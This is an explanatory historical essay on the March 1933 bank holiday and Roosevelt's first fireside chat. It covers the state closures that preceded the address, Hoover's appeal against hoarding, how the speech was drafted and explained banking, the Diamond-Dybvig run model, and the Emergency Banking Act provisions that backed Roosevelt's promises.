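# Roosevelt's first fireside chat and the credibility of official reassurance after a shutdown

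## The bank closures of March 1933 and the reassurances that failed before them

President Franklin D. Roosevelt gave his first fireside chat, a radio address, on the evening of Sunday 12 March 1933, eight days after he took office. Every bank in the country was closed on his order. He explained how banks work and why he had closed them, and he said that the banks reopening from the next morning would be safe places for people's money. People acted as if they believed him. Silber (2009) found in *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* that by the end of the month they had brought back two thirds of the cash they had withdrawn since the panic began. Economists and historians still disagree about how much of this was due to the speech and how much to the policy behind it. The question also matters outside banking, because any authority that shuts something down for safety must eventually announce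 that it is safe again.

### Why a sound bank may be unable to pay

A bank deposit is a debt that the bank owes its customer. The bank lends or invests most of the money and keeps a small part as reserves, meaning currency (notes and coin) in its own vault and, for many banks, a balance at one of the twelve Federal Reserve Banks that make up the American central bank. This system, called fractional reserve banking, works because few depositors want currency on an ordinary day.

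A bank is liquid if it can pay cash now, and solvent if it owns more than it owes. A bank with $1 million of deposits, $100,000 in its vault and $1 million in good mortgages is solvent by $100,000, but it cannot pay out $200,000 this afternoon. In a bank run, many depositors withdraw at once, each afraid that the bank will fail or run out of cash. Because the bank pays depositors in the order they arrive, even one who thinks the bank is sound has reason to come early if he expects the others to come. The bank must then sell assets quickly at whatever price it can get, and the losses can make a solvent bank insolvent.

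An official who calls a bank "sound" therefore addresses only half of a depositor's worry. In 1933 both halves were in doubt. *Recollections of the Banking Crisis in 1933* (Awalt, 1969), by the then Acting Comptroller of the Currency, the federal supervisor of nationally chartered banks, contrasts the crisis with that of 1907, which Awalt called "a money panic". This time people also questioned what the banks' assets were worth, and those who took fright that February had some reason to. *The Collapse of the United States Banking System during the Great Depression* (Richardson, 2007) found from archival records that runs and contagion between banks spread the first panics in autumn 1930, but that insolvency became the main threat as asset values fell. According to the teaching site History Matters, more than 9,000 banks had closed by 1933 and $2.5 billion in deposits had been lost.

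### From Detroit to a national closure

The last and worst of the panics began in Detroit. Depositors had been withdrawing money from the city's banks for more than two years, and by January 1933, according to Awalt, the banks were losing $2.5 million to $3 million a week. The immediate problem was the Union Guardian Trust Company, which owed its depositors about $20.5 million. It had already pledged assets to borrow some $15 million from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), a federal agency that began lending to banks in early 1932. Its unpledged assets could secure at most another $5 million.

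A plan to rescue the trust company depended on Henry Ford, whose company had $7.5 million on deposit there. He would have had to let the other creditors be repaid first. On 13 February he refused, and he told the two federal officials who had come to persuade him that if the trust company did not open, he would withdraw his money from the First National Bank of Detroit the next morning. Awalt puts that sum at $25 million, though Henry Ford II later disputed his figures. Awalt would not let Ford be paid ahead of everyone else, so he decided to keep the two big Detroit banks shut. At about one in the morning on 14 February, Governor William Comstock closed every bank in Michigan for eight days.

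An official closure like this was usually called a bank holiday. Awalt had opposed this one because he was sure it would spread to other states. A depositor in Ohio or Maryland who read about Michigan learned that a governor could lock up people's money overnight, and that only cash already in hand was safe from him. The end of the eight days brought little relief. When Michigan's banks opened for limited business on 23 February, they let depositors have 5 per cent of their money, according to a press report in *Houghton National Bank (Houghton, MI)*.

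Out of fear, people elsewhere began holding cash or gold outside the banks, a practice then called hoarding. Silber measures hoarding by the weekly figures for currency in circulation, which had been steady at about $5.4 billion since the new year.

| Wednesday | Currency in circulation ($ billion) | Events of the preceding week |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February | 5.47 | Detroit's banks go on losing cash |
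| 15 February | 5.56 | Michigan closes its banks |
| 22 February | 5.70 | Ohio denies that it needs a holiday |
| 1 March | 6.43 | Maryland closes its banks; banks in Ohio and Indianapolis limit withdrawals |
| 8 March | 7.25 | The remaining states impose closures or limits; the national holiday begins |

The rise over the four weeks was $1.78 billion, or more than 30 per cent. Only about $0.23 billion of it had gone out by 22 February, eight days after Comstock's order. The other $1.55 billion left in the next two weeks, as closures and limits spread from state to state. This timing complicates Silber's view that the Michigan closure set off the panic. It fits the view of the historian Robert Lynn Fuller, cited by the Cato Institute, that "hysteria" took hold of depositors only after state governments had begun to shut or restrict banks. But governors were also closing banks because people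 were withdrawing money, so closures and withdrawals reinforced each other. Fear that Roosevelt would devalue the dollar added a run on gold.

By Friday 3 March the shortage had reached the central bank. Awalt recalled that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had lost over $200 million in gold and $150 million in currency by the end of that day. The law required it to hold gold worth 40 per cent of the notes it had issued, but according to Silber its ratio had fallen to 24 per cent. Time magazine reported that $350 million had left Chicago's banks in two weeks, much of it withdrawn by banks in the surrounding area.

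President Herbert Hoover had one day left in office. He doubted his legal power to close the banks nationally and would not use it unless Roosevelt agreed and promised to call Congress. Roosevelt would not commit to anything before noon on 4 March, so Federal Reserve officials spent the night trying to persuade governors to close the banks in their states. Governor Pinchot of Pennsylvania, who was in Washington, did not answer his telephone or his door, so they sent a fire engine to wake him. New York and Illinois closed their banks before morning. According to an Associated Press list that Silber examined, which counts the District of Columbia as a state, 28 states had closed their banks by the close of business on 4 March, 10 had closed some or most of them, and 11 were limiting withdrawals.

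Roosevelt's proclamation, issued shortly after midnight on Monday 6 March, suspended all banking for four days, with some exceptions. Dighe (2011), in *Saving Private Capitalism*, points out that a national closure, unlike the state ones, could not set off a rush to withdraw money first, because it had already reached every bank. It also gave officials time to make a plan, which they did not yet have. Walter Wyatt, a Federal Reserve lawyer who worked through those nights at the Treasury, later said that as far as he could tell the incoming administration had no plans for the banks. While the banks were closed, most merchants gave credit or took cheques that they could not yet cash, according to Financial History (2023), and many accepted scrip (private paper money) and streetcar tokens.

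The closure was to run through Thursday 9 March. That day Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act, which set the terms for reopening, and in the evening Roosevelt extended the holiday. Silber says the extension was for three days. Awalt, who witnessed much of what happened that week, and Dighe say it had no end date. Either way, the government had missed its first deadline. On 10 March Roosevelt announced that banks would reopen in stages from Monday the 13th, and on Sunday evening he spoke on the radio.

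### Hoover asks for the money back

President Hoover had already begun a campaign in February 1932, a year before the Michigan closure, to persuade people to bring out the cash they were hoarding. He opened it on 3 February with his *Statement on the Hoarding of Currency* (Hoover, 1932), claiming that the mere creation of the RFC had restored confidence and that hoarding had therefore "recently" shown no net increase. Thirteen days later, in his *Statement on Hoarding of Currency* (1932), he reported "an entire turn in the tide" since he had taken action on 4 February, and said that hoarding had been "greatly on the increase" until a few days before that date. The two statements are consistent only if "recently" meant those few days.

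The Citizens Reconstruction Organization, led by the newspaper publisher Frank Knox, carried the appeal across the country. By 11 March 1932 it had reached 2,395 communities, Hoover told reporters (*The President's News Conference*, 1932), and the press had given it advertising and reading space worth millions of dollars.

The centrepiece was a national broadcast on 6 March, the *Radio Address on the Hoarding of Currency* (1932). Two networks carried it and, like Roosevelt's chat, it explained some banking. Hoover said that each dollar withdrawn forces the bank to take many times that amount of credit away from merchants, manufacturers and farmers. He put the hoarded money at nearly $1.5 billion. He said the fears behind the hoarding came largely from causes that "now no longer maintain", and that the tide had turned. He did not tell listeners that they could have their deposits whenever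 they wanted them. He asked them to return the money as a duty, and called their response a "touchstone of your loyalty".

The RFC backed this with real resources. But it lent to banks against collateral, which limited its help because, as the Union Guardian case showed, a bank in serious trouble has already pledged its good assets. Nobody had promised to pay depositors. Hoover spoke in public of "the strength of our banking system", while Awalt, in his 1932 report to Congress, called it a "fairweather" system.

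The results were small even by Hoover's own count. In a *Message to the Chairman of the Citizens Reconstruction Organization* (1932), he estimated that people had hoarded $295 million between New Year and the start of the campaign, and that $60 million had come back by 23 February. That is a fifth of the recent hoarding and about 4 per cent of the total he named on the radio. The appeal probably does not account for all of the $60 million, since Hoover had already credited the RFC with stopping the outflow before the appeal began. Bank failures levelled off in the autumn of 1932, enough that the Comptroller felt he could resign. Awalt, who took over from him, calls it a lull. Then, in four weeks of 1933, the public withdrew more than the entire hoard Hoover had tried to recover.

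### The governors deny and close

In February 1933, governors offered a narrower reassurance, that their own states would not do what Michigan had done. In Ohio, the office of Governor George White announced on 17 February that there was "no occasion" for him to proclaim a bank holiday. Silber, who quotes it, reads the statement as a sign that Ohio saw the danger of imitating Michigan. That may be right, but recognizing the danger did not supply the banks with cash. Ten days later, twenty Ohio banks with more than $815 million in deposits restricted withdrawals. According to the Associated Press report in *National City Bank (Cleveland, OH)*, six of Cleveland's eight banks limited customers to 5 per cent of their deposits, Akron's banks allowed savers 1 per cent a month, and Dayton's four banks closed completely under a declaration by the city. By then White was promising emergency banking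 laws. His office's denial was still literally true that day, because it covered only a proclamation by the governor, and he had not issued one.

Indiana went further. On 23 February the *New York Times* reported that Governor Paul McNutt, to quiet rumours from Chicago, had declared that there would be "no bank moratorium in Indiana". Four days later a 5 per cent limit on withdrawals took effect in Indianapolis, according to a newspaper report in *Indiana National Bank (Indianapolis, IN)*. By 4 March McNutt was explaining that Indiana would declare no moratorium because a new state law allowed banks to limit withdrawals to a tenth of one per cent. Under that limit, a bank could remain officially open while letting a depositor with $1,000 withdraw only one dollar.

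These denials were what economists call cheap talk, meaning statements a speaker can make as easily when they are false as when they are true. A governor planning to close the banks would deny it, because announcing the plan would start a run, and a governor with no such plan would deny it too. A careful depositor could therefore learn almost nothing from a denial, and he would lose access to his savings if he trusted a false one. Every state had imposed some closure or limit by 4 March, so no governor's promise of normal banking could have held through the fortnight. The governors' failure is weak evidence that words are useless in a panic, because governors could not issue currency to back theirs.

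Maryland's case is the most instructive, because its governor did much of what Roosevelt did two weeks later. Depositors, most of them small ones, had withdrawn about $13 million from Baltimore's banks in a week, almost $6 million of it on Friday 24 February. Late that night, after six hours with the city's leading bankers, Governor Albert Ritchie closed the banks for three business days. "I believe there is no justification for the withdrawals", he said in announcing the closure. He expected the banks to reopen on Wednesday with ample facilities for people's needs, according to the press reports in *Baltimore Trust Company (Baltimore, MD)*. News reports that night wrongly said that the Baltimore Trust alone had lost the whole $6 million in one day, an especially dangerous error to make about a bank with nervous customers. The Associated Press withdrew the report on Saturday, explaining that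 the figure covered all the city's banks.

Ritchie spoke on the radio that Saturday evening. The text of his address, in *Equitable National Bank (Baltimore, MD)*, clearly explains fractional reserve banking. He said that banks lend out deposits for thirty, sixty or ninety days or longer rather than keeping them in their vaults, and need time to turn the loans back into cash, so they physically cannot pay everyone at once. He named the closures in Louisiana and Michigan among the possible causes of the trouble.

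Governor Ritchie's position was coherent. If the banks were solvent and merely short of cash, nobody needed to withdraw, yet withdrawals could ruin them. It looked different to depositors, because only those who had ignored him and withdrawn their money by Friday had it. His promise of a Wednesday reopening rested on a law, not yet passed, that would let banks ration withdrawals. On Wednesday the bill was still in draft, and Ritchie extended the holiday. When the Baltimore Trust reopened on 21 March, after the national closure, it credited its old depositors with 5 per cent of their balances.

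Roosevelt was about to repeat to a national audience several things that officials had already said without success. Hoover had told people that the fear was out of date, and Ritchie had explained why a bank cannot pay everyone at once and had given a date for reopening. Roosevelt had missed a reopening date of his own three days before he spoke. The new Act gave him a source of currency that no governor had, but listeners could not check this for themselves, and banks would begin reopening within hours. On 4 March the Treasury's planners had asked which banks could open quickly and how to keep them open. The second answer depended on the depositors, because the reopening would fail if they demanded more money than the banks had. "No one knew how the public would react when the banks opened", Awalt recalled.

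## How the address was written, broadcast and made to explain banking

### The text and its authors

On Saturday 11 March, the day before the broadcast, Roosevelt read the full text aloud in the White House to William Woodin, the new Secretary of the Treasury; Adolph Miller of the Federal Reserve Board; Louis Howe, his closest political adviser; and Awalt. Woodin thought the speech was great, and Miller said it would accomplish its purpose. Awalt said it was a fine speech, "but", and Roosevelt cut him off with "But what?" Awalt replied that the speech promised to open only sound banks, but that in the hurry there might be some exceptions. Roosevelt told him that opening only sound banks was exactly what they were going to do, and Awalt said no more.

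Awalt wrote this down in 1958, and his wording does not quite match the address Roosevelt gave. *First Fireside Chat* (Roosevelt, 1933), Michael Eidenmuller's transcript of the recording, contains no promise in those words. The nearest phrases describe the first banks to open as ones the Treasury had "found to be all right" or "already found to be sound". Awalt may have been paraphrasing, or someone may have softened the sentence on the Sunday. Either way, Roosevelt seems to have wanted his four listeners' reactions more than their corrections.

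Awalt does not name a drafter, and other accounts differ. The usual candidates are Charles Michelson, the Democratic Party's publicity director; Arthur Ballantine, who had been Hoover's Under Secretary of the Treasury; and Roosevelt himself. In one version, Michelson wrote a first draft, Ballantine replaced it with a better one and Roosevelt revised that. In another, Roosevelt put the drafts aside and dictated the address in his own words. Raymond Moley, the head of Roosevelt's "brains trust" of advisers, was well placed to know, since he was at the Treasury with Woodin and Awalt during those nights. Ballantine published his recollections, *When All the Banks Closed*, in 1948. Both men were writing years later about a success they had shared in, so each had an interest in how the credit was divided.

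The source of the content is better documented. Ballantine, one of the two officials whom Henry Ford had turned down in Detroit a month earlier, stayed on after the inauguration. According to Awalt, Ballantine and a colleague, Jim Douglas, ran the work on the regulations that kept food and other goods moving while the banks were closed. Roosevelt described those regulations in the address as the third stage of the government's response. His reopening timetable repeated a press statement of 10 March. Kiewe's book on the address, *FDR's first fireside chat* (2007), covers the making of the Emergency Banking Act before the speech. That order makes sense because much of what Roosevelt had to explain was the work of the officials who wrote the Act. Several of them had served Hoover, but not everyone from his administration was welcome. Ogden Mills, Hoover's Treasury Secretary, told Awalt that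 he knew he was not wanted.

Treasury officials, some of them Republicans, probably supplied most of the substance, whoever drafted the address. Roosevelt's own contribution is clearest in the changes he made as he spoke.

### On the air

Roosevelt spoke at 10 p.m. Eastern time from the Diplomatic Reception Room in the White House basement. Lim (2003), in *The lion and the lamb*, a study of the language of Roosevelt's chats, describes the room as cluttered and uncomfortable, with a fireplace that nobody used. Harris (2021), in *Celebrating the First Fireside Chat*, points out that nobody called the address a fireside chat that night. Lim traces the name to Harry Butcher of the Columbia Broadcasting System's Washington station, who put it in a press release for Roosevelt's next such broadcast, on 7 May. Roosevelt later remarked that it was odd for the press to use the name even for a talk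 on a very hot midsummer evening.

Lim gives the length of the address as 13 minutes 42 seconds. The recording posted in Smith's *FDR* (2014), a page for the public broadcaster APM Reports, lasts 13 minutes 1 second even though it includes the announcer's introduction, so the surviving copies must differ in speed or completeness. The transcript has about 1,900 words, or about 140 words a minute at the longer timing, which is fast for a man with a reputation for talking slowly on the radio. Lim gives an average of 117 words a minute for the chats and cites 100 as the standard speakers were supposed to keep to.

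The printed text differs from the recording in small ways. Lim explains that the official edition of Roosevelt's papers reproduces prepared versions of the speeches and leaves out changes Roosevelt made while speaking. On the recording he begins "My friends", but Teaching American History's *Fireside Chat on Banking*, which appears to follow the printed text, begins "I want to talk for a few minutes". He also said the majority "of you who use banks" instead of "who use banks", "and so forth" instead of "etc.", and "ought to be explained" instead of "should be explained".

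The changes do not alter the meaning, but nearly all of them make the text more like something a person would say to someone else, and a scholar who works only from the printed page will miss them. *Franklin D. Roosevelt*, an Encyclopedia.com page, reprints an extract showing that the official edition of 1938 compensated by retitling the address "An Intimate Talk with the People of the United States on Banking".

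### The explanation, step by step

Roosevelt began by addressing "the comparatively few who understand the mechanics of banking" and, more particularly, the great majority, who simply made deposits and wrote cheques. He promised to explain what the government had done in the last few days, why, and what the next steps would be. He said he owed them this because the proclamations and regulations were mostly in banking and legal terms, and because people had put up with the bank holiday in good temper.

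He explained the "why" first. Banks invest deposits in bonds, commercial paper (short-term business debts), mortgages and other loans instead of storing them in a vault. These investments, he said, keep "the wheels of industry and of agriculture turning around". Banks hold a comparatively small part of the money in currency, which he said is enough in normal times.

In his next sentence he moved from the single bank to the whole country, saying that all the currency in existence came to only a small proportion of all the deposits. He introduced this with "In other words", but it is a different and more important point. A bank that runs short of notes on an ordinary day can get them from another bank. When people everywhere want notes at once, there are not enough for all the banks, and good management at one bank will not help.

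Roosevelt said that public confidence had been undermined in late February and early March, and that so many people rushed to turn deposits into currency or gold that even "the soundest banks" could not get enough currency. They could not raise the cash by selling assets, he explained, because even good assets could be sold at short notice only at "panic prices far below their real value".

This is nearly all the banking theory in the address, about 240 words, or less than two minutes at Roosevelt's speaking pace. Governor Ritchie of Maryland had covered much of the same ground on the radio two weeks earlier. Ritchie had stressed how long loans take to turn back into cash, while Roosevelt stressed the low prices banks get when they have to sell good assets. This prepared listeners for the remedy, which was to let banks borrow against those assets instead of selling them.

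Roosevelt then explained what had been done, in three stages: his proclamation closing the banks, the Act of Congress and the regulations. He was slightly wrong to say that scarcely a bank in the country was open by the afternoon of Friday 3 March, because New York and Illinois did not close their banks until the early hours of Saturday. The mistake was convenient, since it made his proclamation seem only to formalise closures the governors had already completed. He also passed over the deadline he had missed on Thursday, mentioning the extension of the holiday only as something the new law had made possible.

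It was difficult to address experts and ordinary depositors in the same quarter of an hour, and Roosevelt mostly managed it by saying things twice, once for each audience. For instance, he said that the new notes were "not fiat currency", but did not explain that fiat currency is money backed only by a government's order. People who worried about inflation knew the term and would have been listening for it. For everyone else, he added in the next sentence that the Reserve Banks would issue the notes only on adequate security. He left "commercial paper" and "clearing houses" unexplained too, but listeners who did not know these terms lost very little. Twice he asked a question that a listener might have asked, including the obvious one of why the banks could not all reopen together.

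Roosevelt also slipped in awkward points with the phrase "of course". It occurs seven times in the address, four of them to introduce a limit or condition. The timetable depended on how fast the government could finish its survey. Banks would meet all needs except the "hysterical demands of hoarders". The programme required the public's cooperation, and some banks could not reopen without being reorganized, which might not have seemed obvious to their depositors.

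The order of the argument also mattered. Roosevelt said that some bankers had been incompetent or dishonest and had used people's money for speculation and unwise loans, but he said it about eleven minutes in. By then listeners had heard that the soundest banks had run short, that the law now let them borrow, and when they would open. If he had started with the dishonest bankers, listeners would have wondered about their own. Because he first explained how any bank can run out of cash, they had another explanation for a bank's trouble. Richardson's finding that insolvency became the main threat as the Depression went on suggests that Roosevelt's emphasis was too kind to the banks as a group. It better described the banks he was about to open, provided the examiners had chosen well.

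### A bank that sells and a bank that borrows

A hypothetical bank illustrates Roosevelt's explanation. It owes its depositors 100 and has 10 in currency and loans worth 100, so its capital, the amount by which its assets exceed its debts, is 10. If depositors withdraw 40, the bank can pay the first 10 in currency but has to find another 30.

A bank that sells loans at 70 cents on the dollar in a panic must give up about $43 worth to raise $30, but it can keep all its loans if it can borrow the $30 from a Reserve Bank.

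| | Before the run | After selling loans at 70 cents | After borrowing 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Loans | 100 | 57 | 100 |
| Owed to depositors | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Owed to the Reserve Bank | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Capital | 10 | −3 | 10 |

The sale makes a solvent bank insolvent, even though no borrower has defaulted. The 43 of loans sold for only 30, and the loss of 13 wiped out the capital and left the remaining depositors 3 short. Borrowing avoids that loss because the bank only replaces one creditor with another, and it is no worse off apart from the interest.

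This depends on the loans really being worth 100. Suppose instead that the panic price of 70 is right, because three in ten borrowers will never repay. Then the bank had assets of 80 against deposits of 100 before the run began. Borrowing 30 lets it pay the first people to withdraw, but it then owes 90 in all and has only loans worth 70 to pay with. The Reserve Bank, which holds collateral, takes its 30 first. That leaves 40 for the depositors who stayed, who are owed 60, so the borrowing has made them worse off. Detroit's Union Guardian Trust Company had been close to this position.

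Roosevelt's explanation therefore depended heavily on the phrase "far below their real value," but listeners could not tell whether this was true of their own banks. He could explain how a sound bank can fail, but he had to ask people to trust the examiners about which banks were sound.

### Why understanding the bank does not stop a run

Even if the loans are good and every depositor has followed the argument, depositors can still have reason to join a run early. Without a Reserve Bank behind it, the bank in the table can meet withdrawals of up to about 33 by selling loans and still own enough to pay everybody else. If withdrawals go beyond that, the people who wait will lose something. If everyone withdraws, the bank can raise only 80 in all, so the first 80 depositors (at a dollar each) get their money and the last 20 get nothing. A depositor who expects more than a third of the money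 to be withdrawn is therefore better off trying to withdraw too.

In *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983), Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig turned this reasoning into what became the standard economic model of a run. The model also explains why a bank would expose itself to one. Suppose 100 people each deposit $1, and the bank puts the money into projects that return $2 for each dollar if left to finish but only the original $1 if stopped early. Twenty-five depositors will need their money early, but nobody knows in advance which ones. Everyone would like some insurance against being one of them, so the bank promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early.

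If only those 25 withdraw, the bank pays them $1.28 each, or $32 in total. The other $68 doubles to $136, and the 75 people who waited get about $1.81 each. Since that is more than $1.28, anyone who can wait will want to.

Now suppose one of the 75 believes that everyone else will withdraw. At $1.28 each, the bank's $100 will pay 78 people before it runs out. He will get nothing if he waits, so he withdraws, and so does everyone who thinks as he does. He would also withdraw if he expected only 57 people to do so, because those who waited would then get less than $1.28.

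The same bank can thus have a quiet day or a run, and in both cases all the depositors are acting sensibly on what they expect the others to do. The model's depositors know everything in Roosevelt's two minutes of theory and a good deal more, and they may still run. The explanation could even have made a real depositor more likely to run, because someone who believed his money was in the vault had no reason to hurry until he heard the President say that only a small part of it was there.

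Some people had probably taken a locked door as proof that the money was gone, and they would have learned from the explanation that a bank could be short of cash and still be sound. Knowing this would have made them less frightened once the banks reopened, but they still would not have known what their neighbours would do on Monday morning.

To prevent a run, a policy has to change what happens to depositors who wait. Diamond and Dybvig considered two remedies, which correspond roughly to the two halves of Roosevelt's policy. The first is to suspend withdrawals once the people who truly need money have received it, so that the other depositors know the bank's projects will be completed. This works well only if the bank knows how many people need money. Otherwise, it will shut out some who need it for food or wages. The 1933 bank holiday was a blunt suspension of this kind, and the regulations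 for food and payrolls were meant to let people withdraw money for urgent needs.

The other remedy is a government guarantee of deposits. If a depositor is certain to be paid whatever the others do, he has no reason to withdraw before them, and when everyone knows this the run never starts. A guarantee that works may cost nothing. A central bank that lends freely can have much the same effect, as long as the borrowing bank's assets are good. If the bank in the table could borrow without limit against its loans, it could pay out 40, 90 or all 100 without selling anything, and the threshold of a third would no longer apply.

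In such a model, a speech can change what people expect of one another. Diamond and Dybvig observed that almost anything that depositors all see could set off a run, such as a gloomy government forecast or a run at another bank. A reassuring message that they all see ought to be able to help prevent one. Someone who reads a reassuring notice in his bank's window does not know who else has read it, but each listener to a national broadcast on a Sunday night knew that much of the country was hearing the same thing. But the governors had used radio and newspapers too, so publicity alone was not enough. Listeners also had to believe that others would find the message convincing, and Roosevelt could point to new currency and new lending powers. Whether these were as solid as he made them sound is a separate question from how well he explained them.

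### How plain the language was

Roosevelt told his listeners that there was "nothing complex, nothing radical in the process", and people have admired the address for its simplicity ever since. Moley called it "as simple and moving as any presidential utterance" in the country's history. Lim, who quotes him, doubted it and put the claim to a test. He compared the 27 chats in the official papers with hundreds of Roosevelt's other speeches and messages, and with the radio addresses of Hoover and Truman. One of his measures was the Flesch readability score, which is

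206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word).

Higher scores mean easier text, and the usual advice is to aim for 60 to 70. The chats averaged 57.5, against 59.4 for Roosevelt's public addresses and 63.8 for Truman's radio addresses. The difference from Truman is too large to be chance. The difference from Roosevelt's public addresses may well be chance (p = 0.12), so it is fair to conclude that the chats were no simpler than his other speeches, but not that they were harder. Lim also found that the chats used fewer of the most common English words than any other group he examined.

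These averages cover more than a decade of talks, on subjects from drought to war, so the bank address could differ from them. Its best-known passage, the paragraph on where deposits go, scores about 54 on the Flesch measure, a little below the average for the chats. It has 139 words in five sentences and about 204 syllables. Most of the words are short, but the sentences average nearly 28 words, which lowers the score. Splitting every sentence in half would raise it to about 69 without changing the vocabulary.

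This result reflects the measure as much as the speech. Because Flesch's formula counts full stops rather than the pauses a radio audience hears, it treats Roosevelt's list of the places where money goes ("in bonds, in commercial paper, in mortgages") as part of one long sentence, though a listener hears a series of short phrases. Lim deliberately set delivery aside to study the words, which is reasonable, but his results bear more on how simple the chats are to read than on how easy they were to follow. The fast pace of this chat does support his argument.

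One of Lim's examples is weaker. He finds it ironic that Roosevelt described the first chat as an "elemental recital", as if calling it simple would make it so. That wording comes from the printed text. According to the transcript of the recording, Roosevelt said "essential recital", which makes no claim to simplicity. Lim's general point still holds, because Roosevelt did insist on simplicity elsewhere, for example when he introduced one answer as simple and added that he knew people would understand it.

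Lim also argues that the chats were angrier than people remember, full of attacks on "chiselers" and "prophets of evil", but he makes an exception of the bank address. He counts it among only three chats in which Roosevelt did not attack his domestic critics, and notes that the word "crisis" does not appear in it. Roosevelt did blame dishonest bankers and mock hoarding as "an exceedingly unfashionable pastime". But he described those bankers as a small minority and spoke of hoarding as already over. Hoover had made returning hoarded money a test of loyalty, whereas a Roosevelt listener who had kept cash at home could laugh at hoarders and take the money back on Monday without feeling accused.

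The comparison with Hoover is also evidence against attributing the address's success to simple vocabulary. By Lim's measure, Hoover's radio addresses used more everyday words than Roosevelt's chats did, yet Hoover's 1932 appeal recovered very little of the hoarded money. Roosevelt's advantage as an explainer came more from the order in which he presented his points, and from having a remedy to describe after explaining the problem.

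## What the address promised about reopened banks and what stood behind each promise

After explaining how a sound bank can run out of cash, Roosevelt told people what to expect from their own bank. He gave five main assurances, each with different backing.

| What Roosevelt promised | What stood behind it on the night of 12 March |
|---|---|
| Reopened banks would "be able to meet every legitimate call" for cash | New powers for the Reserve Banks to lend and to issue currency |
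| Banks would open in three stages from Monday | The Treasury's power to license banks, and a published timetable |
| A bank opening later would be "in exactly the same status" as one opening on Monday | One form of licence, without restrictions, for all member banks of the Federal Reserve System |
| State banks outside the System "can and will receive assistance" | RFC loans, and whatever member banks chose to lend |
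| Money was safer in a reopened bank than under the mattress | All of the above, and a private promise about the Reserve Banks' losses |

Roosevelt also said he was not promising that every bank would reopen or that nobody would lose money. He said there would be no losses that could possibly be avoided, and that he could promise "salvation for some, at least" of the banks in trouble. His promise of cash covered only "legitimate" calls, not the "hysterical demands of hoarders".

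The official text in the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Documents and Statements Pertaining to the Banking Emergency* (1933) lacks that exception, so the banks simply "will take care of all needs". It also lacks Roosevelt's remark that people with money in state banks had "no occasion for that worry". Readers therefore got a firmer promise about cash than radio listeners did, but a weaker one about state banks.

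### How new currency could reach a bank

The promise of cash rested on Title IV of the Emergency Banking Act. A Reserve Bank normally lent to its member banks only against assets that the law classed as eligible, such as short-term business debts. Under Title IV, a member bank with no eligible assets left could borrow on its own promissory note, secured by any assets the Reserve Bank found satisfactory. The member bank had to pay interest at least one percentage point above the Reserve Bank's highest ordinary rate.

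The Reserve Bank could then deposit that promissory note with the Treasurer of the United States and receive emergency currency, called Federal Reserve Bank Notes, in return. These notes needed no gold backing, unlike the ordinary Federal Reserve Notes that people already carried. The Reserve Bank could issue them up to 90 per cent of the estimated value of the paper it deposited, or up to the full face value for government bonds.

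Suppose a bank held mortgages that it valued at $100,000, and its Reserve Bank was willing to lend $60,000 on them. The bank's note for $60,000 would support up to $54,000 of emergency currency, and the Reserve Bank would take the other $6,000 from its ordinary supply. Federal Reserve History's *Emergency Banking Act of 1933* describes the emergency currency as "backed by any assets of a commercial bank", which is right in effect, although the assets backed it only indirectly, by securing the bank's note. The Act set no limit on the total amount of emergency currency.

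The Act did not require the Reserve Banks to lend. It said that a Reserve Bank "may make advances", and only on security that satisfied it. The commercial banks owned the Reserve Banks, and Silber argues that this made the Reserve Banks' managers especially sensitive to risk. A cautious Reserve Bank could have refused to lend to a town's only bank because it considered the bank's mortgages poor security. Roosevelt's promise that reopened banks would meet every legitimate call therefore depended on the twelve Reserve Banks choosing to lend.

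### Capital for banks that had lost money

A loan cannot rescue an insolvent bank, so Title III provided for new capital. It allowed national banks to issue preferred stock, which pays a fixed dividend (here at most 6 per cent a year) before ordinary shareholders receive anything. The Secretary of the Treasury, with the President's approval, could ask the RFC to buy preferred stock in a national or state bank.

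Preferred stock brought in money that would absorb a bank's losses before depositors did, whereas the RFC's earlier loans had tied up the bank's best assets as collateral. Roosevelt mentioned briefly that the government could subscribe to part of the new capital a bank might need.

On 12 March, capital from the RFC was still mostly a possibility. According to Wigmore (1987), the RFC had authorized only $15 million by the end of the month, and the big New York banks resisted taking any. Dighe reports that the RFC eventually put $1.17 billion into 6,105 banks, and that by the end of June 1934 it owned 23.6 per cent of the capital of insured banks.

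### The Reserve Banks as guarantors

In minutes that Silber dates to 10 March, the directors of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York recorded that the Reserve Banks would "become in effect guarantors of the deposits of the reopened banks". They added that this was not a legal obligation but "a large moral responsibility".

If depositors ran on a bank that the government had just declared safe, the Reserve Bank would have to lend to it or let it close again publicly. If the Reserve Bank lent and the collateral did not cover the loan, it would take a loss that would otherwise have fallen on the depositors. Awalt later said that officials had counted on this, reasoning that a Reserve Bank that agreed to a reopening "would necessarily be forced to back it one hundred percent".

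On 11 March Woodin sent George Harrison, the head of the New York Reserve Bank, a telegram quoting a message from Roosevelt. The President wrote that the federal government was obliged to reimburse the twelve Reserve Banks for losses on loans made under the emergency powers, and that he would ask Congress to indemnify them. He was confident that Congress would agree.

This was a serious commitment, but Roosevelt had promised only to ask Congress, which could have refused. The commitment also protected the Reserve Banks and gave depositors no claim of their own. Roosevelt wrote in the same message that it was "inevitable that some losses may be made". A Reserve Bank could lose money on such a loan only if the borrowing bank could not repay and its collateral fell short. So Roosevelt had acknowledged that some of the assets behind the new currency might not be good the day before he told the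 country that it was backed by "actual, good assets".

Wigmore says that the New York Reserve Bank was satisfied once it had this assurance. A resolution its directors sent to the Treasury on 12 March, which Silber found in the archives, suggests they were only partly satisfied. They wrote that, "pending the legal assumption" of responsibility by the government, banks should reopen "only with our approval", because the main burden of supporting them would fall on the Reserve Bank.

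The Treasury asked each Reserve Bank to approve the national banks in its district, but approval could be little more than a formality. In San Francisco, the Reserve Bank's governor, John Calkins, opposed reopening the Bank of America, which had 410 branches and a million depositors in California. He relied on an examiner's report from July 1932, while Awalt had a later one showing that the bank was solvent. According to Dighe, Woodin telephoned Calkins and asked whether he would take responsibility for keeping the bank closed. When Calkins said no, Woodin replied, "Well, then, the bank will open."

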